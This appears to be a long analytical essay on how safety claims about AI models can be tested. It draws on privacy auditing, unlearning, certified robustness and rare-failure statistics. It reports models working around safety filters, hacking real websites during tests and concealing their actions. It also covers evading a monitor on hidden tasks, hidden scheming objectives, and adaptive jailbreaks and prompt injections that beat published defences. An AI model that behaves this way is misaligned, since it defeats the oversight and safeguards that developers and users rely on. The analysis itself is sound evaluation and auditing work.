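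They also considered auditors who insert gradients instead of records. A developer can often rule out such attacks by computing every gradient in-house and keeping intermediate models private. The filter can disadvantage people with unusual records, since the model may learn less about them. Modi and colleagues found this effect was mild when minority groups were large enough or the filter removed few records.

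When a developer optimises against a known audit, the audited ε becomes less informative. It may fall because the model leaks less, or because the audit misses more of the leakage. HAMP did well against the standard attack largely for the second reason. This can also happen by accident. If a developer tries fifty settings and keeps the one with the lowest audited ε, it will tend to be one where the audit happened to miss more than usual. The lower bound is still valid, because choosing a low number can't produce a false accusation, but the pass is weaker evidence than it would have been for a setting chosen in advance.

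Auditors can guard against this by keeping some canaries and attacks secret until the developer has finished, and by designing new ones once they know how the defence works. Modi and colleagues expect auditors and developers to keep responding to each other, and call the audited ε a "moving target". If someone finds an attack that beats their filter, the audited ε will rise, but it should not rise above the proved ε unless the code or the proof is wrong. HAMP and the other four defences have no proved limit on how much a better attack could reveal.

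## Which parts of the method depend on a formal bound?

Most safety claims, like the claims for HAMP, rest on tests alone. An audit of DP-SGD also has a proof to work with, and it combines five elements:

1. Universal scope. The developer claims a number, such as ε ≤ 4, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every attack.
2. Refutation by a single attack. The definition of differential privacy limits every attack, so one attack that reliably beats the limit refutes the claim.
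3. Random assignment. The auditor flips a coin for each canary, and so knows the right answer to every guess.
4. A known distribution. If the claim is true, the binomial distribution limits how many guesses are likely to be right, which lets the auditor state a confidence level.
5. A yardstick. The claimed value helps the auditor judge how sensitive the test was. Without the claimed ε of 4, nobody could tell whether the 1.8 that Steinke and colleagues measured was most of the possible leakage or a small part of it.

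Most of the method works without a proven privacy bound. Cebere and colleagues define an audit as a procedure that takes an algorithm and a hypothesis about its privacy, and returns true or false. The audit is valid if it rarely rejects a true hypothesis. The hypothesis can come from a proof, a guess or marketing material, so an auditor could test ε ≤ 4 on a model whose developer never tried to make it private.

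Judging how close the audit's lower bound is to the true ε depends partly on a formal bound. If the proof and the code are correct, the true ε lies between the audit's lower bound of 1.8 and the proven upper bound of 4. If the developer had asserted the 4 without proof, the true ε could be 40, and the gap between 1.8 and 4 would reveal little about the audit.

The audit requires the formal definition of differential privacy, which turns "private" into a number that auditors can test with any attack. Terms like "safe" and "aligned" have no such definition, so anyone making a safety claim has to specify a number for it and where it applies.

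### Five kinds of safety claim

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, contains claims of four kinds:

- A behaviour is rare. Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety filters and other restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.
- A safeguard resists attack. Anthropic has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that is powerful, works on many tasks, and is easy to find and use.
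- Data is absent. A set of 110 web-browsing tests uses environments that are "never seen during training".
- A capability is absent. The model cannot replace the scarce experts whom a team would need to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic calls this threshold CB-2.

The fifth kind of claim is that a model has no hidden objective. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* has a section headed "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals".

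| Claim | What would refute it | Number stated? | Inputs covered | Possible canary | Elements that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare behaviour | Too many cases in a random sample | Yes, 0.01% | Monitored internal traffic | A planted transcript that the monitor should flag | Known distribution, yardstick; random sampling replaces random assignment |
| Resistance to attack | One critical jailbreak | Only for particular tests | Any attack | A planted malicious instruction | Universal scope and refutation by a single attack, or else a known distribution and a yardstick |
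| Absent data | One of the environments in the training data | Zero, by implication | The 110 environments | Records included or withheld by coin flip | All five, if someone flips the coins before training |
| Absent capability | One demonstration | Not for CB-2 | Any use by a well-resourced team | A problem whose answer only the tester knows | Universal scope, refutation by a single demonstration |
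| No hidden objective | No agreed observation | No | Every context | An objective planted in another model | Universal scope; random assignment only in experiments on other models |

The rarity claim gives a number for a specific set of inputs, so an auditor could draw completions at random from the same traffic, count those that show the behaviour, and compare the count with a binomial distribution. A single case would not refute the claim, and neither would a prompt that triggers the behaviour every time, because the figure describes how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary internal use. Unlike a privacy auditor, who can choose the most revealing canary, an auditor testing this claim cannot choose the inputs.

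The figure also covers only traffic that the monitor read. During cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's models hacked real websites in three incidents. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says that the company sampled 0.2% of the traffic where this happened. If the sampling was random and each incident was a single session, the sample had about a 0.6% chance of including at least one of the three.

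Anthropic says only that it has not found a critical jailbreak, so finding one later would not contradict its claim. If it claimed instead that no critical jailbreak exists, a single example would refute that without any formal bound.

A guess about a canary is either right or wrong, but in a test of AI safeguards someone also has to decide which successes count. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic concluded that one was permitted use and that in the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests its policy allows. Four of those ten ended in a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps. Anthropic may well be right that none of this amounts to a serious jailbreak.

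In its claims about attacks, Anthropic gives numbers only for particular tests. On a benchmark of prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that the model reads), a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1. On a different set of coding tasks, an automated attacker that had trained on those same tasks succeeded in 56.87% of attempts, and all of its successes were against an older model that takes over when a safety filter triggers. A DP claim attaches a number to a universal statement, but Anthropic's broad statement about attacks has no number.

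Attacking a safeguard also doesn't show where it isn't running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that no jailbreak test of the filters would have found.

A claim that data is absent from training is the safety claim closest to a privacy claim. Suppose a coin flip decides whether each of 100 records goes into a dataset, and the developer then promises to remove all of them before training. The promise is equivalent to claiming ε = 0 for those records. If it is true, the model contains no information about the flips, so any attack should guess correctly about half the time, and the chance of 60 or more correct guesses would be about 3%. A claim of complete absence therefore implies a bound without any proof. The 110 browsing environments are harder to check this way, because the auditor would need comparable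 environments and a coin flip to separate the two groups.

A single demonstration would disprove a claim that a model lacks a capability, but nobody should attempt one for CB-2. Anthropic uses proxies instead, such as asking experts to rate from 0 to 4 how much the model helped them plan an attack. The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert has rated any Anthropic model at 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. These ratings support the claim, but Anthropic doesn't say what rating would refute it.

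Hidden objectives are the hardest case. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defines misalignment as a property of the computation inside a model and adds that it "need not be observable". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) mostly approves of this definition and quotes Anthropic's example of a model that schemes internally while its output looks harmless. Under this definition, good behaviour cannot establish that a model is aligned, and bad behaviour does not prove that it is misaligned, since it may come from an honest mistake.

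Developers word such claims cautiously. Anthropic (2025) was moderately confident that Claude Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, say they are not arguing that the model meets a preset level of risk.

Anthropic supports its view with a related claim that is easier to test: its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". In one experiment, Mythos 5.1 completed a hidden task without the monitor catching it in up to 22% of attempts. The older Mythos Preview had managed 15% against a weaker monitor. Anthropic decided that the claim was not significantly weaker than before, but the claim doesn't specify what success rate would count as "strong".

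### Can evidence refute a claim that has no bound?

Without a formal bound, a developer can accept evidence against a safety claim and still keep the claim. In its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic reported that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had occasionally concealed what they were doing. It still rated the overall risk "very low", though higher than before. A sceptic might conclude that no evidence can refute a safety claim that lacks a bound.

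Nobody can say how many such incidents a "very low" risk rating allows. The system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally rated alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in a later section. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary on June 25 to match the later section. No experiment could have shown which rating was right. In August, the company raised the rating to "low" because of the hacking incidents, although it believed its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

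Outside reviewers of claims like these judge the argument instead of testing the claim. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR examined the case that AI automating research posed a "very low" risk of catastrophe. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion, but this is not a finding that the risk was high. In a separate review of sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with a rating of "very low but not negligible" but called several of the supporting claims weak. METR would have been less confident in the rating if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

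The sceptic's conclusion is still too strong. A safety claim becomes testable once it states a failure rate, the inputs over which the rate holds, and a rule for what counts as a failure. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, work out the mathematics for claims of the form

average of f(x) over inputs x drawn from D = σ

Here D is the distribution of inputs, f(x) is 1 if the model passes on input x and 0 if it fails, and σ is the claimed pass rate. The auditor should accept the claim if the true rate is close to σ and reject it if the rate is far from σ. The gap between "close" and "far" is g, and either answer is acceptable within it.

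Telling the two cases apart takes on the order of 1/g² random inputs. If the developer grades them all, the auditor can catch a false report by regrading only about 1/g inputs. For a gap of one percentage point, that is about 10,000 inputs and 100 regradings, up to a constant factor. Neither the test nor the regrading requires a theorem about the model.

Such a claim is about an average, so a large enough random sample can support it at a stated confidence as well as refute it. This is an advantage over a DP claim, because no number of failed attacks can support, at a stated confidence, the claim that ε ≤ 4 on every dataset.

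The sceptic can reply that someone has to choose the inputs, the threshold and the grading rule, and that each choice is disputable. The inputs strongly affect the result. Without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful test requests. On Claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%.

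The way testers find their inputs can also bias the measured failure rate. Researchers at Anthropic advise caution about the failure rates in one of their audits because they deliberately searched for interesting failures and often tailored the scenarios to particular models. Developers can bias the rate in the other direction by fitting a model to the test. Couteau and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the auditor collects the inputs after training and that the developer doesn't change the model afterward.

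After the hacking incidents, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. In a congressional letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked which models, time period and types of test these runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that there were only three incidents. Without these answers, it is hard to calculate an incident rate from the three reported cases.

Developers can change their risk thresholds, and thezvi expects them to do so, or find a way to ignore the result, if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless. He also expects them to act if a model seems obviously dangerous without crossing a threshold. This makes the first prediction less alarming, but in both cases the outcome depends on the developer's judgement rather than the threshold.

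Mythos 5.1 is a similar case. Anthropic tested how well a version without the usual safety training could run online influence campaigns, and it scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios. Those scores were in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier, but the company called the result "inconclusive" because they were near the test's ceiling and the targets were simulated users, not people. Both are good reasons for doubt. But if no score on this test could place a model in the higher tier, its results can only be used to support a lower risk rating.

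Graders may also disagree. Of the chemistry experts who rated Mythos 5.1, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Couteau and colleagues allow for such disagreement, but their method then needs a gap more than twice as large as the average disagreement. If the developer's and auditor's graders give opposite verdicts on 1% of inputs, the gap has to exceed two percentage points. That requirement would be fine for a claimed failure rate of 20%, but it would make the method useless for a claimed rate of 0.01%.

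These disputes limit what a refutation shows, but refutation is still possible. DP claims also depend on choices, such as Google's decision about what counts as a record in VaultGemma's guarantee. Once the choices are fixed, evidence can count against either kind of claim. An ε covers every attack on the chosen kind of record, but a failure rate covers only the chosen inputs.

The sceptic is right about claims that state neither a number nor a set of inputs, and developers have some incentive to prefer such claims. A company can avoid the risk of publishing a wrong figure by publishing no analysis. According to Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Google DeepMind acknowledges some concerns about loss of control in its system card for Gemini 3.1 but doesn't analyse the risk in any depth.

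### Making one claim testable

Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 is not close to being able to replace its research scientists and engineers, especially the more senior ones. Its main evidence is that staff have used the model extensively in their daily work. An outsider can do little to check this claim as stated, because it doesn't define "close" or list the tasks a replacement would have to do.

Anthropic also has an internal test called CoBench. It gives a model the company's code, logs and internal messages from some past date and asks it to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. thezvi notes that in the August risk report, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Mythos 5.1 later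 did somewhat better than Mythos 5 on a slightly larger set of problems.

The claim could therefore be reworded as "With a fixed computing budget, Mythos 5.1 finds the cause of fewer than 85% of problems drawn at random from Anthropic's engineering records." This version has a threshold, a set of inputs and known answers. If answers are marked right or wrong and the model's true success rate is 85%, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving 70 or fewer of 100 problems. A score of 70 would be strong evidence for the reworded claim, and 95 would be strong evidence against it.

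But a score of 95 would not refute the original claim, because finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job. METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and found it especially strong on tasks with clear and plentiful feedback, but still below expert level at the judgement that open-ended research requires. A model could reach 85% on CoBench without that judgement, and Anthropic says that a true replacement might score much higher.

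A low score supports the original claim only if Anthropic is right about the 85% and the test brings out the model's full ability. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic has the impression that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have ended its investigations early, but doubts that this changed the score much.

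An outside auditor would also find the reworded claim hard to check, because CoBench uses Anthropic's private code and messages. The auditor would need access to those records as well as to the model.

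## Does the method work for claims that a model has forgotten data or resists attack?

Developers sometimes have to remove data after a model has already trained on it. European law gives people the right to have their data erased in some circumstances, but Gulati and Wunder (2026) note in *Deletion You Can Check* that the law doesn't define how to test a trained model for what remains. Deleting a record from the database leaves the model unchanged. Retraining from scratch without the record would remove its influence, but this usually takes too much computation to repeat for every request. Machine unlearning methods try to get the same result with less computation by modifying the existing model.

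### Certified and approximate unlearning

The records to remove are called the forget set, and the others are the retain set. Certified unlearning comes with a formal bound. In the definition used by Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, a method is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every forget set and every set S of possible models,

Pr[unlearned model ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model ∈ S] + δ

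and the same holds with the two models swapped. The reference model comes from a procedure that sees only the retain set, such as retraining. This is the inequality from differential privacy, applied to a different pair of models. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact, as *The Unseen Threat* (2026) points out.

Approximate unlearning has no such bound. A developer might train the model to do worse on the forget set (gradient ascent), or continue training on the retain set and hope that the forget set's influence fades.

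Canaries need only a small change to test claims that a model has forgotten data. The coin flip now decides whether the developer trains on a record and then unlearns it, or never uses it.

The certificate is stricter than an ordinary privacy guarantee because it covers the whole forget set at once. Suppose an auditor has 20 records and randomly picks ten for the developer to train on and unlearn, which can be done in 184,756 ways. With a certificate of ε = 4 and δ = 0, the probability of producing any given model is within a factor of e⁴ of the same reference probability, whichever ten are picked. The probabilities for any two picks are therefore within a factor of e⁸ of each other, so an attacker can identify all ten records at most 1.6% of the time. With 20 ordinary canaries, each included or left out by a coin flip, and a privacy guarantee of ε = 4, an attacker could guess every flip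 correctly about 70% of the time.

### An audit of several unlearning methods

Sarmasarkar and colleagues used this stricter limit to extend the one-run privacy audit, although they needed several runs to get useful bounds. For each approximate method, they ran training and unlearning 50 times to calibrate the attack and ten more times to test it. On CIFAR-100 photographs with a randomly chosen forget set, the audited ε was 79.5 for gradient ascent and 81.5 for continued training. The results depended heavily on the data, and gradient ascent had an audited ε of only 0.17 on Shakespeare's plays.

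The highest value, 142.5, came from a method with a certified guarantee. The proof was correct but assumed a convex loss, which neural networks don't have. The audit exposed the problem without anyone having to check that assumption.

Model clipping, a method whose certificate does cover neural networks, had an audited ε of about zero at every setting, even when the certified ε was 100,000. This is weaker support for the certificate than it seems, because the audit could not have contradicted any of the larger claims. The auditors had to distinguish only six groups of 750 images, which allows 20 possible assignments. With 100 runs, their formula gives an audited ε of at most about 3.2, even for an attack that never makes a mistake. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also ask how much of the gap between certified and audited ε is due to a weak audit. They tested a simple linear regression with noise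 added at the end, and the audited ε was at most 2.3 when the certified ε was 100. Their main audit also handles only δ = 0, while the certificates allow a small δ.

### What the retrained model is for

Developers often test unlearning without a retrained model by checking whether an attack can separate the forget set from unseen records. If it can't, they conclude that the model has forgotten. Gulati and Wunder checked this test on models that had nothing to forget. They fine-tuned two small language models on 1,000 documents, then fine-tuned fresh copies on only 800 of them. The copies' fine-tuning data excluded the other 200, so a valid test should pass the copies.

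The attack's score is 0.5 if it can't separate the groups, and close to 0 or 1 if it separates them well. On a benchmark of research abstracts, the attack scored 0.47 on the retrained models, which is close to chance. On BookMIA, a benchmark of book excerpts, it scored 0.12 and 0.26, so a developer who had done everything right would have failed the test.

The problem was the comparison group, as it often is in privacy audits that don't use coin flips to decide which examples go into training. BookMIA's "unseen" books come from a different population than the books in the forget set. When Gulati and Wunder replaced them with unused books from the same pool as the forget set, the score rose from 0.26 to 0.52. They tried this on only one of the two models.

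They then tested three approximate methods on the abstracts, where the comparison had proved sound. To pass, a model had to meet three conditions:

- The attack's score is between 0.45 and 0.55.
- The model's loss on the forget set has moved at least half as far as retraining would move it, with little change on the retain set.
- Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, has risen by no more than 10%.

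No configuration passed. In one gradient-ascent experiment, four of the seven settings met the first condition on average, but perplexity on the retained documents rose at least twelvefold, and by a factor of 49 million in the worst case. An auditor using only a membership test would have mistaken this damage for forgetting.

A developer who can afford to retrain can just release the retrained model. Gulati and Wunder therefore suggest retraining a few times to check the test, then using the test to judge cheaper unlearning methods. An outsider can't do this without the developer's help. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that even retraining from scratch doesn't show an outsider that the data was deleted, because the outsider sees only a model and has to trust the developer's account of how it was made.

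### Tests fitted to each record

An average-case test applies one rule to every record, for example that a low loss means the model was trained on it. But some records are easy to predict even for a model never trained on them, and others stay difficult after training. A per-record test involves training many models, some that have unlearned the record and others never trained on it, to measure how that record scores in each case.

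Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, compared the two on photographs that models memorise strongly, which they mixed into the forget set as canaries. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unused photographs, the per-record test caught about 12 times as many unlearned photographs as the other on CIFAR-10 and 9 times as many on CIFAR-100. The choice of canary also mattered, since against one gradient-ascent method the per-record test caught 7% of randomly chosen photographs and 23% of the strongly memorised ones.

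Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found the same weakness earlier, in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. Against the two best unlearning methods they tested, the average-case attack was right less than 55% of the time. The per-record attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the average-case attack. They also planted made-up private facts, false answers and random strings in the fine-tuning data of Google's PaLM 2, then tried to unlearn each kind. The per-record attack was still at least 80% accurate on everything except the random strings.

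A model can also unlearn too much. With one method, the random strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning. By the tenth pass, the attack was as accurate as before unlearning, because the model assigned the strings a far lower probability than a model that had never seen them would. Unlearning can also expose people whose data is retained. On CIFAR-10, one method made the attack more successful on nearly 70% of the retained photographs.

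### Does the knowledge come back?

Some developers want to remove a whole area of knowledge from a model, such as the biology that would help someone make a weapon. Membership tests help little here, because the knowledge is spread over many documents that nobody can list, and retraining a large model without them is rarely feasible. Auditors instead train the model a little more and check whether the knowledge returns.

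Capabilities removed by unlearning usually return after a little further training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that 200 steps of further training restored nearly all the removed performance on a test of hazardous biology, and that none of the unlearning methods it tested were robust to this. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous capabilities. Ten unrelated examples could not have taught the model biology, so the knowledge must still have been there. The survey cites the conclusion that current methods mostly obscure knowledge instead of removing it.

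*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten answers can return after extra training on harmless text that has the same sentence structure as the forgotten text but is about different people or things.

If the extra training does include some of the forgotten data, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that had never seen the data would learn from it too. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) therefore compares its results with such a model. Each model unlearned 10% of a dataset, then trained on a tenth of what it had unlearned. After this training, the forgotten answers were almost as hard to extract from the model that used the best new method as from the comparison model. In a similar test, *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) found that its method resisted relearning better than three common ones but not as well as retraining. So the problem may be partly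 solvable, at least for data that the developer can list.

### A robustness claim with a proof

Claims that a model resists attack can also have formal bounds, and one of the best known has its origins in differential privacy. An attacker can often make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Randomised smoothing, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) describe it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, limits such attacks as follows:

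1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel.
2. Have an ordinary classifier label each copy.
3. Answer with the most common label.

If the classifier gives that label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is more than half, then the answer is the same for every image within a distance

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is about 1.16. A distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to change 1,000 pixels by about 3% of their range.

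The proof uses the two bell curves from privacy auditing. Moving the image by a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r, so the old and new clouds are r/σ standard deviations apart. This limits how differently any classifier can label the two clouds. In the worst case, the label's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above half as long as r is less than R.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so Cohen and colleagues label 100,000 noisy copies of each image and use a lower confidence limit for p, which leaves at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, they certified a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and for 12% at a radius of 3.

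If an attacker changes the answer from within the certified radius, the certificate for that image is false. Either the confidence limit was wrong by chance, or the proof or the code contains an error. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier with a certified radius of 1.26 around one input, but an input 0.8 away got the opposite answer. The theorem is correct, but it assumes exact arithmetic, and computers round. The classifier used traces of this rounding to recognise the original input under the noise. Voráček and Hein warn that a dishonest company could use this trick to deceive a regulator. For the ordinary classifiers they tested, a corrected procedure gave almost the same certificates as before.

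Rounding can also invalidate certificates issued in good faith. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked unmodified models that used other kinds of certificate. They succeeded within the certified radius, where the theory allows no successful attacks, in up to 23% of cases for a simple digit classifier and 15% for a neural network. When they also ruled out rounding errors in measuring the distance, the rates fell but stayed above zero. Rounding errors have also caused differential privacy software to violate its guarantees.

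### Why chatbots lack such a certificate

Randomised smoothing doesn't transfer easily to language models. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that one can't add a small amount of Gaussian noise to text because text consists of separate tokens. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that take both images and text, but only against changes to the image.

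SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in the prompt, comes with a certificate against jailbreaks. Its proof assumes that an attack always fails when at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because an attack's success rate declines gradually as more characters change. The paper replaces the assumption with a failure probability estimated from known attacks. This is more realistic, but the certificate then depends on future attacks behaving like the ones tested.

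### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most safeguards for language models have no formal guarantee, and their developers often test them on a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attackers knew how each defence worked, had plenty of computing power and could keep revising an attack until it succeeded. Some attackers were automated, and more than 500 people took part in a separate competition.

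The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of most had reported rates near zero. Two of the defences mark or repeat parts of the prompt to keep the model focused on the user's request. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, but an automated attacker that adapted to them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues checked the successes by hand to make sure that none exploited errors in the scoring. They tested whether each defence could be broken, but did not try to measure how much effort it would take.

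Some defences have done better. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that an adaptive attacker had limited success against a defence called the Sanitizer, but that attacker had only ten rounds to improve each attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) also allows up to ten rounds. It at least shows how much adaptation helps, because it compares attackers who refine their attacks against a particular defence with attackers who know nothing about it.

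*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol for testing defences that check an AI agent's actions from outside the model. The attacker knows the rules the defence enforces, and the testers also record how much useful work the agent still does. The protocol specifies in advance that if attacks almost never succeed, these defences are meaningfully stronger than earlier ones, and that if attacks often succeed, the low success rates reported so far do not measure security.

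### What changes without a bound

Auditors can test the deletion of known records much as they test a privacy claim, if the developer lets them randomly choose which records to include in training. A deletion certificate sets the limit on leakage. An audited ε of 0.17 is compatible with a certificate of ε = 1 but contradicts a claim of exact deletion. If an approximate method comes with neither guarantee, someone has to decide how much leakage is acceptable, as Gulati and Wunder did with their three conditions.

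A single reliable counterexample refutes a certified radius, just as it refutes a claimed ε. Unproved defences usually come with a narrower claim, such as that attacks from a fixed list succeed 1% of the time. That claim is still correct after an adaptive attacker succeeds 95% of the time. The adaptive result refutes only the broader claim that the defence resists attackers in general, which developers and users may have inferred from the 1% figure.

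The missing bound matters most when attacks fail. If the attackers who broke 12 defences tried as hard to break a thirteenth and failed, that would be real evidence in its favour. But as with the unproved privacy defences, it wouldn't establish a limit on what a better attacker could do.

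## Can testing check a claim that a harmful behaviour is rare?

An auditor can check a claim that a behaviour is rare by running the model on randomly chosen inputs and counting the failures. Even with no failures, a short calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate at a stated confidence level, whereas a privacy audit never gives an upper limit on ε.

### The rule of three

Suppose the model fails on a share p of all inputs, and the auditor picks n of them independently at random. The chance that the model passes every test is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any p that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

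(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so pn is about ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The failure rate is therefore at most about

3/n

This is the rule of three, a Clopper-Pearson limit for a count of zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. For example, after 300 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 1%.

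Supporting a claim that a model fails less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure. A model that only just meets the claim will usually fail this audit, because a model with a true failure rate of exactly one in a million gets through three million tests without a failure only 5% of the time. At a rate of one in ten million, it gets through 74% of the time. A single failure raises the number of tests needed to about 4.7 million.

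Refuting the claim can take far fewer tests. If the claim is true, the chance of seeing any failure in 50,000 tests is below 5%. An auditor who planned 50,000 tests and finds one failure has therefore refuted the claim at 95% confidence.

All this assumes perfect grading. A grader that misses half the failures doubles the upper limit. A grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 harmless outputs produces about 300 false alarms in three million tests, and someone has to check them all.

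Public safety benchmarks are far smaller than three million tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examines eight of them, the largest with 2,100 items. Passing all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, limits a model's failure rate to 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is useful for detecting common failures, because a model that fails 1% of the time would almost never pass all 520 prompts. But a model that fails 0.1% of the time would pass them all 59% of the time.

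### Which inputs the limit covers

The rule requires independent tests, but benchmark prompts often come in families written from the same template. If a model handles one member of a family safely, it will probably handle the others safely too. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, under which 520 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

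The measured rate also depends on whether the tester counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but counted prompts, not responses. The rate per response matters because users receive responses, but nobody can work it out from the published figures.

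The limit also applies only to the population of inputs the auditor sampled. A clean result on one population puts no limit on the failure rate in another, unless the auditor knows something about how the two are related. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The benchmarks may still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests for comparison.

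Tests that better distinguish unsafe models from safe ones can make up for some of the missing volume. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If this team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An auditor trying to tell a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 ordinary prompts to get the same evidence. However, someone has to measure the team's 90% success rate on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur says that almost no laboratory reports such a figure. Another limitation is that a hundred prompts from one attacker, each based on the last reply, count as a single trial.

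### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A tester who records only pass or fail ignores how close each query came to causing a failure. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They use the highest of these probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger set of queries:

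1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each one.
3. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
5. Extend the line to the share that matters, such as one query in 100,000.

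The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies floods and other record events. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of a few standard patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel distribution. Under this assumption, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000. −ln p has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. The forecast probability for the riskiest of 10,000 queries is about 0.2%, and for the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could therefore forecast a serious problem even if no test had produced a harmful answer.

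Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

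Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating it takes a single pass through the model. The same information can appear in many other wordings, which this measurement leaves out. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time.

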